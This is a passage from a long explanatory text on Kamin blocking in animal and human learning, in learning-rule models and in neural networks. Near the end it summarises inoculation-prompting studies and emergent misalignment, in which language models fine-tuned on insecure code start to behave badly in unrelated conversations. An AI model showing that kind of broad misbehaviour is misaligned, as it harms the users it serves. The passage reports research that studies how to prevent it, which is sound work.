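| 16 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 92% |

Under the rule, mixed trials also produce Kamin blocking, but later. B takes 19 cycles to fall below the 0.029 it reaches in Kamin's order. An experimenter who tested B after two or three cycles might conclude that mixing the trials prevents the effect.

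Rats do not follow this prediction closely. Jones and Pearce gave rats hundreds of mixed A+ and AB+ trials, enough for the rule to predict a value close to zero for B, yet the rats still responded more to B than to an uninformative cue. Kamin blocking from mixed trials also seems easier to undo. *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* compared the two schedules directly and found that fear of B recovered after far fewer extinction trials with A when the rats had received both kinds of trial in one phase.

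Reversing the phases makes a larger difference, because the rule then predicts no blocking. After eight AB+ trials, A and B each have a strength of 0.5. Eight A+ trials then raise A to 0.97, but B stays at 0.5, the same as a control cue, because only cues that are present change in strength. Fixman and colleagues include this restriction in the equation as a term that is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent.

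### Backward blocking

People show this backward blocking anyway. David Shanks reported in 1985 that people lower their judgement of one cause after learning more about another cause that had appeared with it. Gretchen Chapman in 1991, Anthony Dickinson and Jane Burke in 1996, and several others found the same. In the allergy task, a volunteer first sees a patient react to apples eaten with beans, then to apples alone. The volunteer's rating of beans falls, although the patient has eaten no more beans.

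Backward blocking also occurs with real shocks. In *Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning*, colours signalled the shocks, and spoken and written instructions told people what to expect if two signals appeared together. One experiment used Kamin's order and the other used the reverse, and both produced blocking, but only in people who had been led to expect a double shock from two signals. This fits the reasoning account, since the argument that B adds nothing to A holds whichever trials came first, as long as the person remembers the compound trials.

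The evidence for backward blocking in Kamin's own rats is ambiguous. The compound-first rats were less afraid of the light than the compound-only rats, and Kamin attributed this to the four-day delay before their test. But the rats also had their noise trials during those four days, so some of the difference could be backward blocking. None of the four groups waited four days without further training, which would have separated the two explanations.

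In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed changing the Rescorla–Wagner rule to give an absent cue a negative learning rate. If B's rate is −0.1 when it is absent, and the error is 0.5 on the first A+ trial after compound training, A gains 0.15 and B loses 0.05. After eight such trials, B has fallen from 0.5 to 0.34. If A instead appears without the outcome, the error is negative and B gains strength, which would explain why fear of B sometimes recovers when experimenters extinguish A.

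The change must apply to only some absent cues. Otherwise every cue the learner had ever met would lose strength on each A+ trial.

The comparator hypothesis needs no change. In this account, the animal compares the cues only at the test, so it doesn't matter whether A gained its strength before or after the compound trials.

### Learning with uncertainty

*Explaining Away in Weight Space* (Dayan and Kakade, 2001) attributes backward blocking to the learner's uncertainty about each cue. Its model extends the Kalman filter, a method engineers use to estimate changing quantities from noisy measurements. The learner assumes that the outcome is the sum of an unknown contribution from each cue, plus random variation.

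For each cue the learner keeps an estimate, which plays the part of V, and a variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. For each pair of cues it also keeps a covariance, which measures how the errors in the two estimates are related. On an A+ trial, the estimate for the absent cue changes by

ΔV_B = covariance of A and B ÷ (variance of A + noise) × (λ − V_A).

In a small example that shows why B falls, both estimates start at 0 with variance 1 and covariance 0, and the noise variance is 1.

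1. On one AB+ trial, the error is 1. Each cue's learning rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), so both estimates rise to 0.33.
2. Each variance falls to 0.67, and the covariance becomes −0.33. The learner has evidence about the total but not about how the cues share it. If A contributes more than 0.33, B probably contributes less.
3. On one A+ trial, the error is 0.67. A has a learning rate of 0.67 ÷ 1.67 = 0.4 and rises to 0.60. B has a learning rate of −0.33 ÷ 1.67 = −0.2 and falls to 0.20.

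With more A+ trials, the estimate for A approaches 1 and the estimate for B approaches 0. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, because evidence for one cause removes the need for another. Van Hamme and Wasserman had to assume a negative learning rate, but here it follows from the calculation. The calculation also leaves a cue's estimate unchanged if the cue never appeared with A, directly or through other cues, because the two have no covariance.

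In this simple version, the order of the trials makes no difference. The table shows the final strength of B under each model after eight trials of each kind.

| Training | Rescorla–Wagner rule | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| A+, then AB+ | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| A+ and AB+ alternating | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| AB+, then A+ | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| AB+ only | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Order matters again if the learner believes the cues' contributions can change over time. The learner then becomes less sure of each cue between trials, and the covariance left by old compound trials has less effect. If each variance grows by 1 between the two trials in the small example, B ends at 0.25 instead of 0.20. The model can therefore fit backward blocking that is as strong as Kamin's effect or weaker, which makes it harder to refute.

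Keeping a covariance for every pair of cues demands a lot of a brain or a network. Dayan and Kakade found an approximation in which the filter acts as a *whitener*, recoding correlated cues into uncorrelated signals. They suggested a network that could do this, and the resulting model still showed backward blocking.

### Fifteen failed experiments

All these theories assume that A+ followed by AB+ produces Kamin blocking. Maes and colleagues wanted a reliable procedure for studying blocking in rodents, but failed to produce the effect in 15 experiments with 299 animals. These were all the animal blocking experiments that Tom Beckers, the group's senior member, had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early ones that had also failed and whose details had been lost.

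In every experiment, the comparison group's first phase used an unrelated cue. The table groups the experiments by procedure and gives the smallest one-tailed p-value for each procedure.

| Experiments | Animals and outcome | Cue A and cue B | Animals per group | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mice, shock | A light and a sound | 10–12 | 0.15 |
| 5–6 | Rats, shock | Two sounds | 12 | 0.08 |
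| 7–10 | Rats, shock | Two sounds | 4 | 0.10 |
| 11–14 | Rats, food | Two sounds | 6 or 12 | 0.19 |
| 15 | Rats, food | A sound and a light | 30 | 0.53 |

The blocked group responded less than the comparison group in eight of the 15 experiments, about what chance would produce. A high p-value does not show that an effect is absent, so Maes and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. Here a Bayes factor gives how many times more probable the data are if Kamin blocking occurred than if it did not. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and a value below a third is substantial evidence against one. No experiment reached 3, and four fell below a third. The factor for all 15 combined was 0.13, so the data were nearly eight times more probable without the effect.

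Some of the procedures closely matched ones that had produced blocking. Experiments 5 and 6 had the same group sizes and numbers of trials as the first experiment in *Reasoning Rats*, but used a weaker shock (0.5 rather than 0.7 milliamperes), female rather than male rats, and white noise rather than a clicking sound as cue B. They produced differences of 0.59 and −0.14 standard deviations, compared with 1.53 and 2.48 in the *Reasoning Rats* experiment.

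The last experiment exactly repeated one by Kathleen Taylor and colleagues, who had found Kamin blocking in 2008 with 14 rats per group (d = 0.81). The journal's acting editor approved the plan in advance, and Maes and colleagues registered it publicly. With 30 rats per group, they had a 93 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The rats had 150 trials with a sound and food, then 50 with the sound, a bright light and food.

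At the test, neither group searched for food more during the light than before it came on. Each of the two sounds drew more responses from the group that had heard it in the first phase than from the other group, so the first-phase training had worked. Both groups also learned to respond to the light when it was later paired with food on its own, so they could see it. Maes and colleagues concluded that the sound had completely overshadowed the light in both groups.

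This was the best planned of the 15 experiments, but it provides little evidence about Kamin blocking because the comparison group learned nothing about the light, which left no learning for blocking to reduce. It does show that even a faithful replication may not reproduce the ordinary learning that blocking depends on.

Experiments 2 and 3 had the same problem. In Experiments 1 and 6 to 10, both groups almost stopped responding during cue B. Maes and colleagues argued that strong fear in the blocked group means that blocking was absent. This is only partly convincing, because an animal that has stopped responding cannot show whether its fear is moderate or extreme. They therefore repeated the analysis with only the six experiments that had neither problem, and the Bayes factor was 0.20, which is still evidence against blocking.

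### Whether similar cues prevent the effect

Soto replied in 2018 that most of these failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments (5 to 14), both cues were sounds. Several recent theories hold that an animal treats two similar cues less like separate parts and more like a single new pattern, so what it has learned about A carries over only partly to AB. If half of A's strength of 0.942 carried over in the earlier example, the error on the first compound trial would be 0.53 instead of 0.058, and the animal would still have much to learn.

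The main evidence comes from rabbits. If two cues each predict an outcome, an animal that treats them as separate should respond more to both together than to either alone. In 1994, E. James Kehoe and colleagues found that rabbits did so when one cue was a sound and the other a light, but not when both were of the same kind. Soto simulated three theories that incorporate this difference, and all three predicted weaker Kamin blocking for similar cues. Soto published the simulations two years before the failed experiments, so the explanation was not invented to fit them. But Soto knew of no experiment that had directly tested the prediction.

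Maes, Krypotos and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Their most damaging point is that other experiments, including those in *Reasoning Rats*, had found Kamin blocking with two sounds. The theories allow for this by letting animals treat similar cues as a single pattern to varying degrees. Blocking disappears completely only when animals treat the cues entirely as one pattern, and the theories do not predict when that will happen.

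They also found the evidence on similar cues less consistent than Soto had suggested. In one experiment, pigeons responded more to two visual cues together than to either alone when the cues lasted 30 seconds, but not when they lasted 10. In another, animals did not respond more to a combination of cues than to each cue alone, even though the cues were of different kinds. The few experiments that varied the similarity of cues in a blocking design used honeybees, and similarity seemed to matter little.

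The rats' behavior is also hard to reconcile with two of the three theories. If little carried over from A to AB, responding should have dropped when B was first added to A. Maes and colleagues had the relevant records for five of the ten experiments with two sounds. Responding dropped in two of them, and neither drop was statistically significant. The same two theories predict weak responding to B in both groups, but the rats responded strongly. The third theory, by Soto and two colleagues, predicts this strong responding because it assumes that the animal treats A, B and AB as signs of one hidden cause. That assumption makes it difficult to explain why similar cues can overshadow each other.

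Soto had also suggested that the effect might have been too small to detect. Maes and colleagues calculated that if each of the ten experiments had at least a 70 percent chance of detecting it, the probability of all ten failing was below 0.01 percent. But they based the 70 percent figure on published experiments, and they had argued that journals favour successful ones, so the true effect may well be smaller than the published effects.

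If the true difference were 0.81 standard deviations, as in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the probability of all ten experiments failing would be about 0.3 percent, given their group sizes. If it were half a standard deviation, the probability would be about 7 percent. The failures are therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the literature suggests under these conditions, but not against a moderate one.

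### Cues of unequal strength

Salience is a better candidate explanation for the experiments with mice. Soto suggested that the mice noticed the sounds much more than the lights, which would explain both patterns in the data. When the sound came first and the light was added, the sound would have overshadowed the light, so neither group learned about the light. When the light came first, it would have been too weak to block learning about the sound.

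We can estimate the size of the second problem with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The mice in Experiment 1 had only six A+ trials with the light. At a learning rate of 0.3, six trials would block 88 percent of the learning about B, but at a rate of 0.1, only 47 percent. Half the usual strength might still be enough to stop a mouse from searching for food. But the mice in Experiment 4 had 54 A+ trials, so a short first phase cannot explain the result there.

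Other experiments support the general idea. Vincent LoLordo and colleagues reported in 1982 that lights do not readily block learning about sounds when the outcome is a shock. According to Soto, *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016) found that a visual cue blocked learning about a sound in mice only after much more training than the mice needed to respond fully to the visual cue. The rule can explain this if responding levels off before associative strength does. Experimenters who end the first phase when responding stops rising may therefore end it too soon to produce blocking.

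Maes and colleagues accepted salience as a possible cause of some of their failures. They pointed out that it has opposing effects, because a very salient A should block B more strongly but also overshadow it more in the comparison group. Soto treated two experiments with mice as ordinary bad luck, but Maes and colleagues did not accept that these were uninformative. Together the two experiments gave a Bayes factor of 3.19 in favour of no effect.

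Seraganian argued in 2022 that Kamin had avoided the problem by matching the cues. The noise and the light each produced strong fear after about eight pairings with shock, and learning about one did not noticeably speed up learning about the other. Seraganian also argued that many of the cues in the failed experiments were less independent than they seemed, because they shared a rhythm. In an earlier experiment, dogs that had learned to lift a paw for a pulsed tone but not a steady one immediately did the same with pulsed and steady lights. A mouse that had learned about a flashing light might therefore respond to a pulsing tone without having learned about the tone.

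In Seraganian's own experiment with pigeons, described earlier, both tilted lines and sounds blocked learning about colours, although lines and colours are both visual. This result does not support a simple rule that similar cues fail to block each other.

Another objection was that Maes and colleagues averaged several test trials, whereas Kamin used only the first. Because the outcome is omitted on these trials, both groups lose their responses and become more alike. The objection is reasonable in principle, but their published first-trial figures do not support it. In Experiments 12, 13 and 14, the blocked groups made 5.7, 4.7 and 3.4 more visits to the food tray during cue B than just before it, and the comparison groups made 5.5, 5.1 and 3.4. Only Experiment 11 had a sizeable difference, 2.5 against 4.2, with six rats in each group.

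Seraganian also criticised the reliance on one kind of comparison group. Other kinds might well have produced a difference between the groups, but several can produce one even without Kamin blocking, for the reasons given at the start.

### A virtual water maze

Blocking can also fail to appear in people. In *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (Deery and Commins, 2025), 60 adults searched a circular virtual pool for a hidden target. One group had eight trials with a bright light on the north wall, then eight with a green square added on the east wall. The target was equally far from both. One comparison group skipped the first phase, and the other had a small green triangle in place of the light.

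At the test, only the green square remained. If the light had blocked learning about the square, the first group should have searched less in the correct quarter of the pool than the comparison groups did. It spent 54 percent of its time there, compared with 59 and 46 percent for the comparison groups, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.478). All three groups were well above the 25 percent expected by chance, so they had learned to use the square.

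Deery and Commins had expected to find Kamin blocking. They thought the result favoured the theory that people build a mental map and add new landmarks to it automatically. Derek Hamilton and Robert Sutherland had earlier found the effect in a similar task, but they ran 20 trials before the new landmarks appeared and 12 afterwards, and used four landmarks in each set. With so many landmarks, people may attend to only a few.

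The new result is not strong evidence against the effect. With three groups of 20, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of the size Deery and Commins had planned for (f = 0.3). The square may also have been less redundant than the added cue in Kamin's design, because two landmarks fix a position more precisely than one.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Neither side denies that Kamin blocking exists. Maes and colleagues pooled their 15 comparisons with 11 earlier ones from two papers that some of them had worked on, and the Bayes factor rose above 100 in favour of the effect. The combined set includes nearly every experiment of this kind that they had taken part in, so it should be free of the bias from publishing only successes.

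The pooled figure combines two very different sets of results. Averaged across animals, the blocked and comparison groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations in the 15 failures, or 0.28 in the six without floor or ceiling problems. In the 11 earlier comparisons, the average difference was about 1.45. Luck alone doesn't explain a gap that large well, and neither does the similarity of the cues, since the earlier experiments also used two sounds. Some other condition probably matters, but nobody has identified it.

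Effects other than Kamin's also fail in this way. Schmidt and De Houwer note that overshadowing in rats weakens with long training, long cues, closely spaced trials, or an outcome that follows the cues less reliably, and that researchers sometimes disagree about which conditions matter. This weakens any argument that a theory of learning must be wrong because it does not produce Kamin blocking in a particular experiment.

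Failures to find Kamin blocking do less to weaken the idea of a shared prediction error, which, as Soto points out, never depended on Kamin blocking alone. Overexpectation and unblocking also support it, as do experiments showing that animals learn less about a cue when the outcome is just as likely without the cue. The failures matter more for anyone who uses Kamin blocking to test something else, such as a drug, an illness or a computer model, because a missing effect is informative only if the same procedure reliably produces the effect in ordinary learners.

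## Kamin's effect in networks that learn by changing weights

Maes and colleagues did not identify which condition kept their rats from showing Kamin blocking. Artificial networks are easier to study because the experimenter chooses the learning rule and can inspect every weight. For the simplest networks, the experimenter can work out from the rule whether blocking will occur, without running an experiment.

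### The delta rule

Sutton and Barto (1981), in *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks*, pointed out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the same as the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960 for networks with a single layer of weights. To see why, take a network with one input for each cue and a single output. The input x is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and the output is the sum of each input times its weight. Let the loss be half the squared error,

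E = ½(λ − Σwx)².

Changing each weight by −η ∂E/∂w, as before, gives

Δw_X = η(λ − Σwx)x_X.

When a cue is present, x is 1, so this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with w in place of V and η in place of αβ. When a cue is absent, x is 0, so its weight doesn't change. Salience corresponds to the size of the input. An input of size s adds sw to the prediction, and that contribution changes by ηs² for each unit of error, so doubling the input makes the network learn about the cue four times as fast.

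Gluck and Bower worked through Kamin blocking with the Rescorla–Wagner equation, then introduced the delta rule as the learning rule of many network models of cognition. A one-layer network trained on squared error must show blocking, with the same strengths as in the earlier example (0.029 for B and 0.5 for the control cue), so a simulation could only confirm the arithmetic.

Most networks have a *bias*, a weight whose input is always 1, which can make blocking look weaker than it is. The bias acts like a cue that is present on every trial, much like the chamber in which a rat receives its shocks. Suppose every trial ends with the outcome and each phase is long. After A+ training, A and the bias each have a strength of 0.5, so B learns nothing when it is added. The network still gives an output of 0.5 to B alone, all of it from the bias. In a comparison network trained first on an unrelated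 cue, the bias ends at 0.67 and B at 0.17, so the output to B alone is 0.83. The blocking index is then only 0.4, even though B's weight in the first network is zero. Adding trials with no cue and no outcome lowers the bias and removes the problem.

### Training on probabilities

Networks that sort inputs into categories usually learn from a different loss, called *cross-entropy*. The network converts the sum of its weighted inputs, u, into a probability,

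p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)),

and the loss on a trial with the outcome is −log p. The weight of each cue present then changes by

Δw = η(1 − p).

The term in brackets is again a prediction error that all the cues share. If A alone gives p = 0.99, the gradient on B's weight is 0.01 on the first AB+ trial. In an untrained network p is 0.5, so the gradient on the control cue's weight is 0.5, or 50 times as large.

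Under squared error, the blocked proportion stays the same however long the compound phase lasts. Under cross-entropy it shrinks, because p approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so B's weight keeps growing, though slowly. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) proved for a simple case with one hidden layer that u grows no faster than the logarithm of the training time.

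With a learning rate of 0.3 and no bias, the network needs about 340 trials with A alone to give the outcome a probability of 0.99. The table shows the probability the network then gives the outcome when B appears alone.

| AB+ trials so far | B after A+ training | Control cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

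The proportion blocked, measured by the weights, falls from 98 percent after one trial to 53 percent after 10,000. The gap between the two weights widens to about 2.3, half of A's head start, and stays there, but it affects the probability less and less. Between 8 and 24 compound trials, the numbers Kamin compared, the proportion blocked falls only from 97 to 95 percent, so an experiment as short as his could hardly have distinguished the two kinds of loss.

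Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analysed the *hinge loss*, a common choice that changes the outcome more. This loss is zero once the output reaches 1. If A alone has already brought the output to 1, B receives no gradient, and Kamin blocking is complete and permanent.

*Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has the opposite effect. On AB+ trials the error changes the weights of A and B equally, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged, but the decay steadily reduces it. If each step removes 0.01 percent of every weight, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. Eventually A and B have the same weight, and no trace of the first phase remains. A report on whether a network shows Kamin blocking therefore means little unless it includes the loss function, the decay rate and the length of the second phase.

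### What hidden units change

Most networks have hidden units between the inputs and the output, and some of these may respond to a compound of cues as a whole. Suppose n hidden units are active when cue A appears alone, and another n when cue B appears alone. When A and B appear together, half of each group becomes inactive and n new units, specific to the compound, become active. Training changes only the weights from the hidden units to the output, to reduce squared error.

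1. A+ training gives A a strength of 1, spread evenly over its n units.
2. On the first AB+ trial only half of those units are active, so the prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.5.
3. The 2n active units share this error, and each gains 0.25/n.
4. When B appears alone, half of its n units carry that gain, so the response is 0.125.

Without the first phase, the error in step 2 would be 1 and the final response 0.25. The blocking index is 0.5, whereas the same training would have blocked B completely if every unit had stayed active. This applies Soto's argument about similar sounds to a network. The overlap also limits what the test can detect. If AB activated an entirely new set of units, nothing would carry over from A to AB or from AB to B. Neither network would respond to B, so the test would be uninformative.

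Another difficulty is that when hidden units also learn, training on A can at first speed up learning about B instead of blocking it. Suppose all cues reach the output through one hidden unit that adds up its inputs, and every weight starts at 0.01. The gradient on B's incoming weight is the prediction error times the unit's outgoing weight. A+ training that brings the prediction to 0.942 also raises the outgoing weight to about 0.97, so the first gradient on B is 0.97 × 0.058, or 0.056. In a comparison network that skipped the first phase, the error is 1 but the outgoing weight is still 0.01, so the gradient is 0.01. B's incoming weight therefore initially grows almost six times as fast in the network trained on A first, where blocking should make it grow more slowly.

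The control cue overtakes B later because the network has far more error to correct, but a short compound phase could give the wrong answer. The comparison that Maes and colleagues preferred for rats also solves this problem. If the second network first learns about an unrelated cue, its outgoing weight is also 0.97, and the control cue's gradient is 17 times that of the blocked cue.

No published experiment seems to take a standard deep network through Kamin's two phases with a control of this kind. Searching for one is awkward because "blocking" has yet another meaning in this field. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses it to mean gating the input to one of two pathways, so that the pathway receives no gradient for part of the training. Meanwhile, the other pathway has to learn only what the first leaves unexplained. This is similar to a shared error,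 but here the experimenter stops the pathway from learning, whereas Kamin's rats stopped learning because of what they already knew.

### Redundant features trained together

Machine-learning researchers have done much more work on a related question: whether a network learns both of two image features when each reveals the image's category. Both features are present from the start of training, so these experiments test overshadowing. Even if a network showed strong overshadowing, that wouldn't tell us how it would respond to a cue added later.

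Tachet des Combes and colleagues called the problem *gradient starvation*. They considered a category in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second. Neither feature occurs outside the category, so both are perfectly reliable. Once the common feature has made the network confident, the error is small on every example, including those with the rare feature. They proved that if one example in ten contains the rare feature, and training stops when the network is 99.99 percent confident about every example, its confidence in the rare feature alone is at most 72 percent.

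Most of the shortfall must come from the common feature, because rarity alone would not cause it. In a one-layer network trained only on the rare feature, a tenth as many updates would still produce a confidence of about 99.9 percent.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. The network classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2 percent of the unaltered ones, although the shapes that distinguish cats from dogs were present throughout training. They reported no results for a network trained on unaltered pictures, so we don't know how much the network would have learned from shape without the brightness cue.

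*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that comparison for simpler images, in which a symbol and a pattern each indicated the category. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Cues in training | Accuracy on symbols alone | Accuracy on patterns alone |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 100% | 39% |
| Pattern | 33% | 99% |
| Both | 33% | 96% |

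The network learned the symbol easily when trained on it alone, but after training on the symbol and pattern together, it did no better on symbols than if it had trained only on patterns. Training on both barely reduced what it learned about the pattern. This is overshadowing in the strict sense, and it is far more lopsided than the equal split that the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts for equally salient cues.

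*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the theory to features that differ in strength. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network trained on cross-entropy with weight decay when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

One of its experiments used handwritten digits, with the low digits (0 to 4) in one category and the high digits in the other. Each digit was red or green, and its colour agreed with the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited a network that used shape alone to 75 percent accuracy. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 percent on the test, while one trained on grey digits scored 73.0 percent, so a network could learn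 the shapes quite well when no colour competed with them.

The paper's remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. It raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 68.4 percent. The network still learned about colour, but it also learned about shape, which usually determined its answers in the test. In a second task, networks sorted 162,000 photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Accuracy on blond men, who made up less than one percent of the training set, rose from 40 to 83 percent, while average accuracy fell from 95 to 92 percent.

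The same remedy, a penalty on large outputs, would probably make Kamin blocking worse. With the penalty, the best value of u is finite. If A+ training has already brought a one-layer network to that value, B receives no gradient on the first AB+ trial or on any later one. A remedy for overshadowing can therefore fail to help a cue introduced later, which is a good reason to treat the two designs separately.

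### Which feature a network favours

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) examines which of two redundant features a network favours and what happens to the other feature in the network's internal activity. Hermann and Lampinen generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained two standard image networks on sets in which two of the three properties always went together. They then froze each network and trained a *decoder*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from that activity.

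Colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was always much easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so a network's structure seems to determine which cues are salient to it before any training.

In some layers, the losing property was harder to decode after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would not lower a redundant cue's strength below its starting value unless the prediction was too high. The decoding result may not contradict the rule, since a decoder measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen found that ordinary training also partly suppressed properties unrelated to the label, so suppression isn't specific to cues that lose a competition.

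A further experiment made one feature easier to learn and the other more reliable. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. A single layer of weights could extract the feature in the first half, while the one in the second half required hidden units. The harder feature agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, yet the networks relied more on the easier one even when it agreed only 80 percent of the time. An animal following Mackintosh's attention rule would have shifted its attention to the better predictor. These networks had no mechanism for redirecting attention, and the feature they could learn fastest had already removed much of the error.

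### A recurrent network that reproduces Kamin's design

Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, did use the two phases. Their model is a recurrent network, in which units feed activity back to each other. Each unit is modeled on a common type of cortical neuron and has two compartments. One receives the outcome, and the other receives the cue and activity from the rest of the network. Learning adjusts the connections to the second compartment until it predicts the activity of the first. After training, the cue alone produces the pattern of activity that previously required the outcome.

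A surprise signal controls the speed of learning. For each cue the model computes an expectation between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the activity resembles the pattern for the outcome. When the outcome arrives,

surprise = 1 − (expectation from A + expectation from B).

In the simulation of Kamin's design, A appeared alone for 100 trials and its expectation came very close to 1. When B was then added, the surprise and the learning rate were both near zero. When both cues were present from the first trial, their expectations summed to 1 but neither reached 1 alone, a result called overshadowing. Making one input 20 percent stronger gave that cue the larger share of the sum. Training A and B separately and then together made the surprise negative and produced overexpectation.

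The model also learned from mixed trials, in which the outcome always occurred, A appeared 80 percent of the time, and B appeared only on some of the trials with A. The expectation from B rose at first and then gradually fell to zero, even when B accompanied A seven times out of eight. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the same rise and slow fall when A+ and AB+ trials alternate.

These results show that a circuit with fairly realistic neurons can produce Kamin blocking. They don't show that recurrent networks tend to produce it by themselves, because Vafidis and Rangel built the effect into the surprise equation. Each cue has its own population of neurons, which learns independently to predict the whole outcome. Only the summed expectation connects the populations, and if each had its own surprise signal, the network would learn about B as fast as about a control cue. Vafidis and Rangel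 acknowledge that separate populations are easier to justify for a sound and a light than for two similar cues.

### Training prompts that make a trait unsurprising

Large language models offer a looser parallel. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training its weights further on a smaller set of examples, and the model may pick up unwanted habits along with the intended ones. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent this by asking the model for the unwanted habit during training.

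In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then showed both traits in unrelated conversations. They repeated the training with a line before each problem, "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested this model without the line, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. A line asking for capitals had the reverse effect.

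Their explanation is that the line makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. This explanation does not draw on Kamin's effect, but the two are easy to compare. The line is cue A, because the model already answers in Spanish when the line is present. An ordinary request is cue B, and a Spanish answer is the outcome. During fine-tuning A and B occur together, and because A already predicts the outcome, little error remains to connect Spanish with ordinary requests. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary requests are hardly a new cue. The model has already received many of them and usually answered in the language of the request.

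In most of these experiments, the line already had a meaning for the model before fine-tuning. One experiment instead trained cue A first, which makes it closer to Kamin's design of A+ followed by AB+. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these lines before every example. The line about Bob kept Spanish from spreading to other contexts about as well as an explicit instruction did, but it had no such effect without the first stage. The line about Alice was only partly effective against capitals. The evidence is thin because only one of the two cues succeeded, though that success is what one would expect from Kamin's design.

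Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, identified a simpler process that explains part of the effect. A model fine-tuned with the same line before every example may tie everything it learns to that line, whatever the line says. Removing the line at test time then weakens all the new traits. They repeated or extended seven experiments, adding models trained with irrelevant lines such as "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York." In several experiments, irrelevant lines also suppressed some traits, occasionally as much as the relevant ones. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the effect this process explains, and the share seemed to vary greatly between experiments.

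In conditioning terms, an irrelevant line is a new cue that accompanies the ordinary request from the first trial of fine-tuning. If it suppresses the trait, the effect resembles overshadowing, and a model trained with it corresponds to the rats Kamin trained only on the compound. The resemblance to Kamin blocking therefore depends on whether a line that already elicits the trait suppresses it more than an irrelevant line does.

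In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant lines made both traits spread more widely instead of suppressing them. But in Riché and Warncke's version, the relevant line suppressed both traits, though it named only one. Replacing it with thousands of rewordings brought back the wanted trait and some of the unwanted one. Each of their results came from a single training run, on fairly small models.

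They set aside one group of relevant lines as a confound. These lines asked for exactly the behaviour in the training examples, such as writing insecure code, so the model had almost no error left and may have learned very little of anything. This case is the most like Kamin's, though it is a failure for a developer who wants to keep one trait and lose another.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger comparison with irrelevant lines, which it calls placebos. The comparison concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Across three models with 6.9 billion weights each, strong lines asking for the bad behaviour reduced its frequency from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent and worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when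 the line was present at the test, though the bad behaviour should have returned in full if fine-tuning had merely tied it to the line.

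## Kamin's effect inside attention layers and language models

When a language model learns from examples in its input, its weights stay fixed, so any Kamin blocking has to arise in the network's temporary activity. Some attention layers keep a table of numbers that changes with every example they process. In one kind of layer, these changes exactly follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule for modeling how an animal's associations change on a trial.

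### Keys, values and queries

An attention layer passes information from earlier items in the input to later ones. For each item it computes three lists of numbers. The *key* labels the item, the *value* contains the information to pass on, and the *query* determines which earlier items the current item draws on. The layer compares the current item's query with the keys of earlier items and returns mostly the values whose keys match.

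Qiao treats the key as the cue, the value as the outcome, the query as the test cue and the layer's output as the response to that cue. If the input describes a patient who ate apples and had a reaction, the key represents the apples and the value the reaction. If beans then appear with no outcome, the query represents the beans.

The usual kind of attention, called *softmax attention*, stores every earlier key and value, which becomes expensive when the input is long. *Linear attention* keeps only a table of fixed size, the state S. Each item changes the table by

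S ← S + kᵀv,

where k is the key, v is the value, and kᵀv is every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. The response to a query q is qS. In the simplest case, each food has its own row and the outcome is a single number, so the table is just a list of associative strengths. An AB+ trial adds 1 to the rows for apples and beans, whatever those rows already contain.

DeltaNet, a version that Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses

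S ← S + βkᵀ(v − kS).

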